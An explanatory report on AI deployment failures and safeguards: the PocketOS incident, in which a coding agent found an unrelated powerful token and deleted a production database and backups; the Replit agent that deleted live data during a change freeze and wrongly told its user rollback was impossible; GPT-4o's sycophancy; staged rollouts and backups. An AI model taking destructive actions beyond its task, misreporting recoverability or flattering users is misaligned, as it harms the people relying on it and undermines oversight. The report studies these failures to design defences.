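Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* and the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* both describe a 30-hour outage. In Crane's post, however, 30 hours is how long he had waited for Railway to tell him whether it could recover the data. By then the rental firms were working again from a three-month-old backup, with large gaps. Crane announced on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). So the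 recent data came back only after two to three days.

Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He confirms the request and the powerful token but disagrees with Crane about the backups. He writes that Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site for every customer, and that the deletion only made the ordinary backups look unavailable on the customer's screen. He does not say which copy Railway used for the recovery.

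Customers could hardly have relied on those disaster backups. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a customer reported deleting the wrong volume with the same API request and asked for any copy Railway might have (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and did not mention disaster backups. By antjanlaban's account, a person made that mistake, so the API was dangerous even when no AI was using it.

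### The agent's "confession" and the Replit deletion

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had violated every principle in its instructions. Crane calls this a written confession. The reply is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model produces text that fits the conversation so far, which by then included the deletion, the instructions and a request to explain. The model might well have produced a similar apology whatever had led to the deletion. Futurism also warns that Crane's account relies heavily on the AI's diagnosis of itself.

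The agent said it had broken a rule against destructive *git* commands, which alter the stored history of a project's code. Read literally, the rule did not cover what the agent did, because a request to delete a Railway volume is not a git command. The agent also quoted an instruction never to guess, which fits better but is too vague for any software to enforce.

Records that existed before anybody asked for an explanation, such as the request itself and the token's permissions, are better evidence. Engineers can learn from them how the deletion was possible, but not why the model produced the request. They can design protection without knowing the reason, because the request would have had the same effect regardless.

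In an earlier incident, an agent was wrong about whether its own action could be undone. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was testing an agent from Replit, whose product builds and runs apps from plain-language requests. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted live data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a freeze meant to prevent any changes. The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work. In posts that LatestLY reproduces, he repeated this claim and then corrected himself, writing that "the rollback did work".

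A Replit spokesman told IT Brew, in *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, that the agent had "hallucinated" the answer. The company has since made the agent search Replit's documentation before it answers such questions. That should help, but users also need a list of available backups and a restore button that work without the agent. If Lemkin had believed the agent and started to rebuild, he would have given up data he could still recover.

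In both cases, an agent doing development or testing work could reach live data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by automatically separating development databases from production ones, and announced a mode in which the agent can only plan. Replit's saved copies survived the deletion and Lemkin could restore his data from them himself, whereas Crane had to wait for Railway's staff.

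### Permissions, backups, delays and confirmations

A token that could only manage web addresses would have prevented the deletion. Crane complains that nobody can limit a Railway token in this way. Abdelwahab answers that Railway offers tokens for a single workspace, project or environment, though he concedes that the steps for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious. Both are partly right, because narrower tokens existed, but these three kinds limit where a token works, not what it can do there. A token for the production environment would presumably still have allowed the agent to delete the production volume. Only the fourth kind on his list, which Railway designed for outside apps, lets a user grant particular permissions.

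Abdelwahab would prefer agents to use a dedicated connection that offers a fixed list of tools and leaves no token on the user's computer. He claims that an agent with this list cannot "go rogue". That claim is too strong, because the list gives no protection if the agent can find another token in a neighbouring file, as the agent at PocketOS did.

The second protection is to store backups separately from the data they protect. Railway's documentation page *Backups* warns that wiping a volume deletes all of its backups. Crane had missed this warning, and he describes such a backup as a copy in the same blast radius as the original. It protects against a bad change to the data, but wiping the volume is a common-cause failure that removes the data and the backup together. Another customer, tlonny, had raised the problem earlier in *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*, fearing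 they might wipe the live volume by mistake while clearing test volumes. Other users advised keeping copies elsewhere.

Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* gives the same advice and explains how to send a daily copy to separate storage. The copy also needs separate credentials, or an agent with a powerful token could delete both the original and the copy. Somebody also has to test the backup. In October 2026 an agent reportedly deleted the finished edit of a season of Sweden's version of *The Challenge*, a television contest, and the editors had to start again from the raw footage because the backup system had failed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*. Railway's guide recommends a restore drill, in which the customer loads a copy into a scratch database, checks it, and records the recovery time and recovery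 point.

Delayed deletion is the third protection. When a customer deleted a volume on Railway's website, the company kept the data for 48 hours and emailed a link to restore it. The API had no such delay because, Abdelwahab explains, automated programs relied on it to carry out each command immediately. Railway's support staff knew about this gap, and the employee who answered antjanlaban on 13 April described it precisely. A reply to sungkhum in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* confirms that Railway added the same 48-hour delay to the API after the PocketOS incident. Railway now also delays the deletion of the backups.

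The 48-hour delay still has limits. A reply in *Production Data Loss* (muckenhammer-create, 2026) suggests that it covers a volume that a customer deletes but not one they wipe and reuse. Somebody also has to notice the deletion in time. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, but if nobody at a company works weekends, the delay after a Friday afternoon deletion would end on Sunday, before anyone returned to work.

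The last protection is a confirmation before an action that nobody can undo. Crane wants one that an agent cannot complete by itself, and suggests typing the volume's name or approving the deletion by text message or email. Typing the name does not meet his requirement, because an agent can do that too. Approval by text message works better, as long as the agent cannot read the messages. If confirmations are too frequent, people begin to approve them without reading. A company can avoid this by requiring them only for the few actions it cannot reverse, but it has to know which actions those are.

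### Which actions can be undone

An action is *reversible* if somebody can restore the earlier state exactly. It is *compensable* if a second action can make up for most of its effect without restoring the earlier state. It is *irreversible* if neither is possible.

| Action by an agent at a rental firm | Class | Remedy | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes the daily price of a car | Reversible | Write the old price back | Bookings that customers made at the wrong price |
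| Charges a customer's card | Compensable | Pay a refund | Fees, and some days without the money |
| Emails the customer list to a stranger | Irreversible | None | The stranger has the list |

Whether an action can be undone depends on the system around it as well as on the action itself. On 24 April 2026, customers who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to reverse the deletion, but as far as they could tell, a deletion through its API was permanent. A few days later, both kinds of deletion were reversible. Engineers can therefore make many actions easier to undo. Avinash Rajeev of the consultancy PwC, interviewed by IT Brew, recommends leaving critical changes to an ordinary script that also writes an "undo file", which records the original state or the exact opposite operation.

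Devvret Rishi of Rubrik, which sells a tool for rewinding agents' changes, told IT Brew that actions outside a company's own systems, such as bank transfers, are harder to undo. Returning to an earlier version of a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, does not undo what the model has already done.

### Transactions for agents

Databases have long used *transactions* to undo incomplete work. A transaction groups several changes so that either all of them take effect or none does. For example, to move a booking from one car to another, a program must free the first car and reserve the second. The database keeps both changes provisional until the program commits them, and discards both if anything fails before then.

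An agent's task rarely fits into one transaction, because it may last for hours and involve outside companies that will not hold a payment or an email until the task is finished. A method called the *saga* instead gives each step a compensating step. If a later step fails, the system runs the compensating steps in reverse order. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) traces the method to a 1987 paper by Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem and applies it to agents.

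Suppose an agent reserves a car, charges the customer $200, sends a confirmation, and then fails to arrange the insurance. The saga sends a correction, refunds the $200, and only then releases the car. If it released the car first, another customer could take it while the original customer still held a confirmed and paid booking. A compensating step can also fail, for instance if the customer has closed the card account. The AAM/5C design therefore tests each plan, including its compensations, in an isolated copy of the system before proposing it.

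*GoEX* (2024) was an early proposal to build undo into the software that runs an agent. It lets the agent act first and has the user check the result afterwards. This is often easier than judging a command in advance, since a person who cannot read code can still see that half the bookings are missing. The user can then undo the action if it is reversible. GoEX also limits how much harm an action can do, which it calls "damage confinement". Only this limit helps with irreversible actions, because checking them afterwards is too late.

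Later systems record more about each step. *SAFEFLOW* (2025) logs each action's identifier, time, source, destination and completion status. It also keeps a graph of dependencies between steps, so that when one fails, the system rolls back or replans only the steps that relied on it. STRATUS (Chen et al., 2025) has a property called "transactional no-regression", which means that a repair must not leave a system worse than before. A review of the field, *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), describes this property as the agents' version of a rollback mechanism.

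The same review cites a count by Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), who confirmed 547 safety failures by coding agents among 16,586 reported issues. They rated 326 of the failures as high or critical, and more than 65% happened while the agent was fixing a bug or setting something up. Similarly, the PocketOS agent was trying to fix the credential mismatch when it deleted the volume. The count cannot show how often agents fail, because people rarely file reports about tasks that went well. It suggests that being able to undo an agent's actions matters most during repairs, when the agent has a reason to remove things.

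There is less evidence about how well undo works for agents. *DART* (2026) reports one of the more relevant tests. Its method finds the failed step, identifies which earlier points are safe to return to, and permits a rollback only if doing so preserves later work that other steps have already committed. It recovered correctly in cases where simpler local recovery failed, repeated less work than restarting the whole task, and permitted no unsafe rollbacks in an audit across five domains. That last result is encouraging, but a system that refused every rollback would also achieve it, so a buyer should also ask how often the system recovers.

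### What a restored copy erases

DART's condition about later work addresses the main weakness of simple backups, which is that restoring a snapshot also erases any good work done since it was taken. In a notice quoted by The Stack, Replit warns users that a rollback also removes their later edits, changes to the database and the agent's record of the conversation.

In an invented example, a rental firm takes a snapshot at midnight. At 10 AM its agent halves the prices of 200 cars by mistake, and staff notice at 2 PM, after 60 more customers have booked. Restoring the midnight snapshot corrects the prices, but it also deletes those 60 bookings and every booking from the ten hours before the mistake, even though the customers still have their confirmations and will turn up.

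*Point-in-time recovery* reduces the loss. The database continuously logs its changes, so staff can rebuild it as it stood at any moment the log covers. Railway's version creates the rebuilt database beside the live one, which keeps running. The firm could rebuild the state of 9:59 AM, copy only the 200 correct prices into the live database and keep all the bookings. If 25 of the 60 customers had booked at half price, staff would still have to find those bookings and make the commercial decision whether to honour them. A record of dependencies like SAFEFLOW's would help only with finding them. According to Railway's guide, the feature cannot restore data from before the customer switched it on.

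Code complicates the choice further. Neon, a database company that sells snapshots for this purpose, notes that agents often change an app's code and the structure of its database together. If a user reverts only the code, the old code may query a table that no longer exists. Reverting both avoids the mismatch but erases more of the later work. Replit now partly separates the two cases. According to its *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, a checkpoint captures files, conversation and connected databases. In its database guide, Replit tells users to restore a live database by point-in-time recovery.

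PocketOS probably faced this problem twice. Its first restoration lost three months of bookings. By the time Railway recovered the original database, the rental firms had been working in the restored one since the weekend, so the recovered data would have lacked whatever they had entered since, and somebody had to merge the two. An agent that resumes from a restored copy can also repeat payments it no longer has a record of, much as a firm may send orders twice after an outage.

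### What a rule or contract could check, and who should bear the duty

A customer or an inspector can test most of these protections without knowing anything about the model. They can create a throwaway volume, delete it through the website, through the API and with each kind of token, and see whether the delay applies every time. This test would have exposed the gap at Railway in a few minutes. They can also check whether a token made for one job works for another. To test recovery, they can restore a database from the separate copy, without using the original, and compare the time taken with the time promised in the contract. Crane also wants providers to publish recovery commitments. These should include a deadline for telling the customer whether recovery is possible, because Crane spent those 30 hours without knowing whether to wait or to rebuild.

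Much of the argument after the incident was about blame. Crane blamed Railway more than Cursor. According to Computing, many X users replied that PocketOS had given an unreliable agent too much access. Both criticisms have some merit, but a rule should be based on who can most easily and reliably prevent the next deletion.

The cloud provider controls deletion delays, token permissions and where backups are stored. Railway's change to its API protected all its customers at once, including those who make mistakes by hand. A warning in the documentation protects only those who read it, and Abdelwahab says that many of Railway's newer customers arrive through an agent and have a much wider range of experience than the engineers the company built its product for. The law could reasonably make delayed deletion the default and let customers switch it off for data they must destroy immediately.

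The user should keep and test the separate copy, because only the user knows how much data loss the business can tolerate. PocketOS also failed to keep the token away from the agent, although the company did not know how powerful the token was.

The tool maker controls what the agent can read and which commands it can run without approval. Crane quotes Cursor's claim that its guardrails can stop commands that would alter or destroy production systems. A buyer could test such a claim by hiding a dummy token in an unrelated file, giving the agent a login that fails, and seeing whether it uses the token. The buyer would need to repeat the test many times because the same model can act differently on each run.

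The model developer can train a model to ask before it destroys anything, and could measure how often it still fails to ask. A contract could require the developer to disclose that rate. But the rate will never be zero, and the developer doesn't control the access tokens or backups at a company that uses the model, so this duty can supplement the others but not replace them. In the days after the recovery, Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Anthropic or Cursor.

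The car rental firms had the least control. They had bought software from PocketOS and had probably never dealt with Railway, Cursor or Anthropic. A firm that lost bookings would normally have to claim against PocketOS, which would then have to recover the money from its suppliers under the terms it had accepted. If those terms exclude liability for lost data, a small company like PocketOS has to cover losses caused by weaknesses that only its suppliers could have fixed.

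## The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew, and staged rollout

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after everyone had received it. The problem was hard to notice because ChatGPT kept answering promptly, and the users who tried the new version before its release had liked it. PocketOS's customers had a clearer sign of failure when their bookings disappeared.

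Developers usually guard against bad updates with a *staged rollout*, in which they release a change to a small share of users first and expand it only if predefined metrics stay within limits. OpenAI tried the update on a small group and still missed the fault.

### What changed in training, and what the checks found

OpenAI published two accounts of the update within about a week. The shorter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to giving too much weight to short-term feedback. The longer, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains the training. In the last phase of training, the model writes responses, *reward signals* score them, and the training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals cover such things as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. Their relative weights shape how the model behaves.

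The April update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery. OpenAI called this an early assessment and gave no figures for the effect of any single change.

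Researchers call the resulting behaviour *sycophancy*, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. As well as flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI.

Before the release, OpenAI had checked the update in four ways:

- Offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test tasks in areas such as maths, coding and personality, generally looked good.
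- Safety evaluations looked mainly for help that the model might give to malicious users, and for bad answers on subjects such as suicide.
- In an A/B test, a small number of users received the new version, and OpenAI compared their ratings and usage with those of other users. They seemed to like it.
- Expert testers talked to the model at length. Some said that it felt slightly off, but they worried more about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy as the problem.

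None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy, even though its Model Spec, the published description of how its models should behave, discourages it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI had deployed a model whose goals clearly differed from those the company wanted.

OpenAI released the update with good metrics, despite a few testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision. It trusted the metrics too much, because the A/B test relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks that had helped to train the model. If a model is trained to win approval, a trial that measures approval will probably show success. This is a common-cause failure in the checks themselves. The only warning came from the testers, whose impressions did not depend on users' clicks.

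### Five days in April

OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. It then watched early usage and user feedback for two days, and by Sunday it was clear the model was misbehaving. Late that night OpenAI changed the *system prompt*, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version. This took around 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new faults.

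ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI did most of its monitoring after all of them could receive the update, which defeats much of the purpose of a staged release. If OpenAI had held the update at 5% of users for the same two days, it would have exposed at most about 25 million people, though it might have taken longer to recognise the problem because a smaller group produces fewer complaints.

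A hacker who calls himself Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the system prompt before and after the rollback, and pointed to differences that might explain the flattery. This is weak evidence about the cause, because OpenAI had changed the prompt on Sunday night to suppress the behaviour. The two versions would have differed even if training alone had caused the flattery.

OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle. It has since promised to describe even subtle changes, test for sycophancy before a release, and offer some updates to volunteers first. It also promised to block a launch over behaviour problems even when the evidence is only qualitative. This last promise addresses the April decision most directly, but it gives testers little protection from being overruled unless someone has the authority to stop a release that everyone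 else wants.

### How a staged rollout works

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), which the security company wrote after a much more disruptive update, describes how staged rollout works. Engineers first release a change to a *canary* group. If it passes there, they promote it to successively larger *rings* of machines. After each promotion they wait and collect data, and they roll the change back if they find a problem.

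The team has to choose its measures before the rollout starts. Some count technical failures, such as crashes and slow answers. Others assess output quality, for instance by having reviewers count how many answers in a sample praise a bad idea. The team compares the new version's results with those from users who still have the old version during the same hours, because people ask different things on a Monday morning than on a Saturday night.

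Each measure needs a stop threshold. Setting it in advance makes it harder for managers to explain away a bad result when a launch date is near. But tight thresholds cause false alarms. If a team tracks 20 independent measures, and each has a 5% chance of crossing its threshold by luck, the chance that at least one does is 64%. Teams can therefore make each threshold harder to cross, or respond to a noisy measure by pausing the rollout while a person investigates.

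The waiting time should depend on how long a failure takes to appear. A crash may show up within an hour, but an error in a program that prepares monthly invoices may take a month.

With *automatic rollback*, software returns users to the old version as soon as a serious measure crosses its threshold, without waiting for a meeting. This works best early in a rollout. If 1% of users have the new version, the old one is still running for the other 99%, so the software can quickly move the 1% back. After a complete release, engineers may first have to find enough computers to run the old version again, so they should keep it ready for a while.

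### What a clean trial can prove

If a canary group has 10,000 conversations with a new model and nobody finds a dangerous answer, the trial cannot prove that the true rate of dangerous answers is zero.

If conversations fail independently, each with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. When *p* is small, the bound is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 10,000 conversations without a failure, the bound is 3 in 10,000, so a service with 100 million conversations a day could still produce up to 30,000 dangerous answers every day.

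The next table applies the rule to an invented rollout plan for a service of that size. The last column shows how many bad conversations a day could still occur after full release, even if the stage had no failures.

| Stage | Share of users | Waiting time | Conversations | Daily failures still possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 0.1% | 2 days | 200,000 | 1,500 |
| Second ring | 1% | 3 days | 3 million | 100 |
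| Third ring | 10% | 7 days | 70 million | About 4 |

These bounds assume that people notice and report every failure. If they report only one in a hundred, the bound is a hundred times higher, and a canary stage with no reports could still mean up to 150,000 failures a day. The bounds also assume that the conversations are independent, which they are not if a few enthusiasts hold most of them, and that the canary group resembles later users. Volunteers who like to test new software, for example, may rarely ask about a divorce or a frightening symptom.

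A larger trial would not have exposed the problem with the GPT-4o update. The A/B test counted users' approval as success, so ten times as many users would only have made OpenAI more certain that people liked the update. The rule of three applies to rare failures that somebody can recognise, whereas this update changed the tone of a great many answers.

### Anthropic's three faults

A rollout can also fail when the company measures the right property but the signal is too faint to notice. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how the quality of its Claude models silently degraded in August and early September 2025. The models themselves had not changed, but the systems that ran them had faults that lowered the quality.

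The first fault began on 5 August and sent some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had configured for much longer texts. At first this affected 0.8% of the model's requests. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread work across servers, which accidentally sent many more requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the share reached 16%. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Some had many, because the system tended to send a user's follow-up messages to the same server.

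On 25 August, a wrong setting introduced the second fault. It made Claude occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or make obvious errors in computer code. The third fault came from an attempted improvement at about the same time. Anthropic rewrote the weighted random draw that picks each next piece of text and removed an old workaround, believing that it had fixed the underlying problem. The workaround had been hiding a deeper fault in the *compiler*, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips. With the workaround gone, the most probable piece of text could disappear from the draw. Whether this happened depended on unrelated details, such as which operations had run earlier, so the same question could succeed once and fail the next time.

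Anthropic ran tests, had engineers do spot checks and deployed changes to canary groups first, but none of this caught the faults in time. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so its test scores hardly changed. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, which protected users but slowed the search for examples. The three faults produced different symptoms on different machines, and the complaints looked random.

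A serious fault can be hard to detect if it affects only a small share of requests. Suppose, for illustration, that users give a thumbs-down to 2% of normal answers and 4% of faulty ones. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, the overall rate rises from 2% to only 2.016%. A team would need about 12 million answers from before the change and as many from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. If the team compared the faulty servers directly with the others, it would need only about 1,100 answers from each group. Engineers can find such a fault much sooner if they break their measures down by server, type of chip and length of request.

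Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic did not open an investigation until late that month. On 12 September it reported in *Model output quality* (2025), its public incident log, that it had found the causes and deployed a fix for each. Willison (2025) pointed out in *Anthropic status* that the first fault alone had lasted almost a month.

Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters and developed evaluations that better distinguish a working system from a broken one. It also promised to run quality tests continuously on the live service. Live testing is especially important for the first fault, because a test sent straight to a correctly configured server cannot detect that users' requests are going elsewhere.

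### CrowdStrike's update to every machine

Anthropic's routine change of 29 August made an existing fault much worse, and engineers did not at first connect the change with the complaints. CrowdStrike had also treated one kind of change as less dangerous than others. Its Falcon *sensor* is a program that watches a customer's computer for attacks. CrowdStrike released new versions of the program first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But the company also sent out frequent files that described new patterns of attack, and these went to all machines at once, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024).

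On 19 July 2024 one of these files made the sensor look for a 21st item in a list of only 20. The sensor read beyond the end of the list, and Windows crashed. Earlier tests had missed the mismatch because they accepted any value for the 21st item, so the sensor never had to read it. The program that checked new files also wrongly assumed that the sensor would supply 21 items. Several earlier files of the same type had worked, so the company trusted its checks more than it should have.

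CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports that more than eight million devices had crashed by then. The withdrawal protected machines that had not yet received the file but did not repair the others. Part of the sensor loads early in a computer's start-up, so a machine could crash again before it could fetch a corrected file. CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of its Windows sensors were back online on 29 July, ten days after the withdrawal.

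If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of the machines and waited an hour, it might have crashed only about 80,000 of them. Customers buy security software partly because it reacts quickly to new attacks, and every hour of delay leaves them exposed. But this failure appeared almost at once, so even a short wait would have helped greatly. CrowdStrike now releases these files in stages and lets customers decide where and when to install them.

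A rule on staged rollout should therefore cover every change that can alter how a system behaves in use. If it covered only new models, it would miss Anthropic's change to its servers and CrowdStrike's data file. It might also miss OpenAI's update, since the company regarded it as subtle.

### Access by customer group

A company can also stage a release by customer instead of by random sample. OpenAI did this with GPT-6 Astra, which it launched on 3 September 2026. In *Path to Astra* (2026), it had announced that the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them without a person guiding each step. It delayed parts of the development and release, and paused some training, while it strengthened its safeguards. It planned to give the most advanced cybersecurity functions first to a small group of testers, and later to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

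The ordinary version also arrived in stages, going first to organisations with access to OpenAI's Daybreak cybersecurity platform, according to Infobae's *Sam Altman se disculpó por el lanzamiento “caótico” de GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Paying subscribers complained that they had no date for when they would get it. Mint's *GPT‑6 Astra rollout* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for a "messy rollout" and said that subscribers to the expensive Pro plan would be next. The company compensated the other subscribers for each day they waited. Within days the model began to reach the $20 Plus plan, but no date had been announced for free users, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s most powerful AI model is now available*.

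Choosing customers reduces the risk of misuse, because the company knows who they are and can remove one who breaks the rules. But it is a poorer way to find out how the model will behave with everyone else. Security specialists may never start the kind of personal conversation where GPT-4o's flattery did harm, so their experience gives little assurance that a new model is free of that problem. To use the statistics above, a company that releases a model by customer group also needs a random sample at each step. It may well put its best-paying customers first for commercial reasons, whether or not they are the safest group to start with.

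### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and switched it off for everyone on 12 June, although it had found no fault in the model. The US government had imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the US, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that Anthropic offered to selected partners. The order arrived at 5:21 PM, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all customers.

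According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic considered the finding too narrow to justify recalling a model with hundreds of millions of users. The company had an interest in that conclusion, though it also said that researchers at a US government testing centre agreed that its safeguards were extraordinarily strong. Bove (2026) confirms in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that officials cited national security.

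The models returned in steps. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day on Anthropic's own services, with other companies' cloud platforms to follow. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that blocks suspicious requests. The company says it stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless programming work more often. When it blocks a request, the older model Opus 4.8 answers instead, which is a form of graceful degradation.

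The order applied to some users, but Anthropic could comply only by cutting off all of them. A company that can reliably tell its users apart can limit a withdrawal to some of them, just as it can limit a release. But checking nationality would require users to hand over identity documents, which is a lot to ask for an event that may never recur. Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout, so customers who had prepared to switch could move to those.

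### What a rollback cannot reach

Some harms take longer to develop than a company can practically wait before releasing an update to everyone. A person who asks a flattering chatbot for advice every evening may come to no harm for weeks and then leave a job or stop seeing friends. OpenAI conceded that it had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time, and that more people were using it for deeply personal advice than a year earlier. A company can keep a small, random group on the old version for several months and compare them with users of the new one. This may reveal a slow harm, but by then most users will have been using the new version for months.

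Waiting longer also makes a rollback harder, because people may build software that depends on the current version's behavior or grow attached to its style. Infobae reports that OpenAI upset users in 2025 when it suddenly withdrew GPT-4o altogether during the launch of its successor, GPT-5. Companies can reduce the disruption by giving notice and keeping the old version available for a time. But if the old version is dangerous, a long notice period prolongs the danger, so companies need to decide beforehand which faults justify immediate withdrawal.

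Every withdrawal described so far was possible because the company ran the model or controlled the updates. A company that publishes a model's *weights*, the numbers it learned in training, lets anyone copy the model and run it on their own computers. After the GPT-4o rollback, the commentator Paul Roetzer, quoted by the Marketing AI Institute, said that nobody could roll back an open model in the same way. The publisher can offer a corrected version, and websites can stop distributing the old one, but nobody can make everyone who has a copy delete it.

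Users who depend on a particular version benefit from this because no company or government can take it away overnight. For the same reason, a developer should test a model more before publishing its weights than before updating a hosted service. It can first run a staged rollout on its own servers and publish the weights only after slower harms have had time to appear. But that trial cannot show what people will do with the model once they can retrain it and remove its safeguards.

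### Change plans that a regulator approves in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has a legal procedure for software that keeps changing. A device maker normally needs a new authorisation before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. If a company retrains an AI model every few months, repeated reviews would be slow and expensive, and patients might be left with an outdated model. In 2022 Congress therefore gave the FDA explicit power to approve a *predetermined change control plan* together with the device. The maker can then make the planned changes without a new application each time.

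Under guidance the FDA finalised in December 2024, a plan has three parts. The maker describes the intended changes, sets out how it will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The changes must keep the device within its intended use. If a retrained model fails its test, the maker should record the failure and not install that version.

The following entry is invented. It concerns software that marks chest X-rays with a possible collapsed lung so that a radiologist reads them first.

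| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Planned change | Retrain the model up to four times a year on images from new types of scanner. The purpose and the patient group stay the same. |
| Test data | 3,000 images from five hospitals that did not supply training data, including 300 collapsed lungs. |
| Pass mark | The lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the share of collapsed lungs found must be at least 90%. False alarms must not exceed 8% of healthy lungs on any type of scanner. |
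| Release | Two hospitals for 30 days, then all hospitals. Both stages need a report from the radiologists. |
| Rollback | Return to the previous version within four hours if false alarms exceed 12% on any day with at least 200 images, or if a review confirms that the new version missed two cases the old one finds. |
| Main risk | The model may improve on new scanners and get worse on old ones, so the test data include both. |

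A version that found 285 of the 300 collapsed lungs would pass the first part of the test, with a measured rate of 95% and a confidence interval of about 92% to 97%. The company could not use this entry to make the software look for broken ribs as well, because that would be a new purpose.

Under such a plan, the company decides what counts as failure before it has results, when it has less reason to bend the answer. Routine updates also stay fast. CrowdStrike, for example, could have kept sending new files every day under a standing plan that required a canary group and an hour's wait. European rules similarly require firms to put cautious limits on newly deployed trading algorithms.

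The method fits a general chatbot less well. The X-ray software has one purpose, and a later examination can show whether it was right. People use ChatGPT for homework, programming and grief, and nobody can write a pass mark for each use. A plan with the wrong measures would also have approved the GPT-4o update, since the offline tests and the A/B test both looked good. A regulator would have had to notice that the company had no test for a behaviour its own Model Spec discouraged. A reviewer can find such gaps without advanced statistics by comparing the published list of unwanted behaviours with the list of tests that can block a release, and can ask the company to explain each one.

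## Experiments on whether backup models fail together

OpenAI and CrowdStrike had to withdraw faulty updates that had already reached millions of people or machines. A company with backup systems may be able to keep its service going, because the backups can take over from a failed system or outvote it. Backups protect users only if the systems fail at different times. Software engineers tested whether ordinary programs do so in the 1980s, and researchers have since tested language models.

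### What a second channel buys

Engineers call each of the parallel systems a *channel*. Suppose each of two channels fails on 1% of requests. If the failures are independent, both fail on 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01% of requests, or one in 10,000.

Suppose that a tenth of the failures have a common cause that disables both channels at once. The joint failure rate becomes 0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)², or about 0.11%, which is about eleven times the rate for two independent channels. Nearly all of it comes from the common cause. The second channel is still worth having, because it cuts failures from 1% to 0.11%. But a third channel with the same weakness would lower the rate only to 0.10%, whereas three independent channels would fail together once in a million requests. Halving the share of failures that have a common cause would help far more, lowering the rate for two channels to about 0.06%.

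The calculation also assumes that somebody can tell when a channel has failed. A language model appears to be working normally even when its answer is wrong, and comparing two models can show that they disagree but not which one is wrong. Some systems stop when there is a disagreement. Swedish railway signals in the Gothenburg area, for example, turned red if two separately written programs gave different results. A system that has to keep working needs at least three channels so that it can follow the majority, and with three, the majority is wrong whenever two make the same mistake.

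### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program separately, and the finished system runs all the versions and chooses its output by vote. Supporters expected separate teams to make different mistakes. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this in a large experiment.

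Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program for a simplified anti-missile system. The program reads radar reflections, checks fifteen mostly geometric conditions, and determines whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. The researchers then ran the programs on a million more tests and compared their outputs with those of a reference program that had already passed several million.

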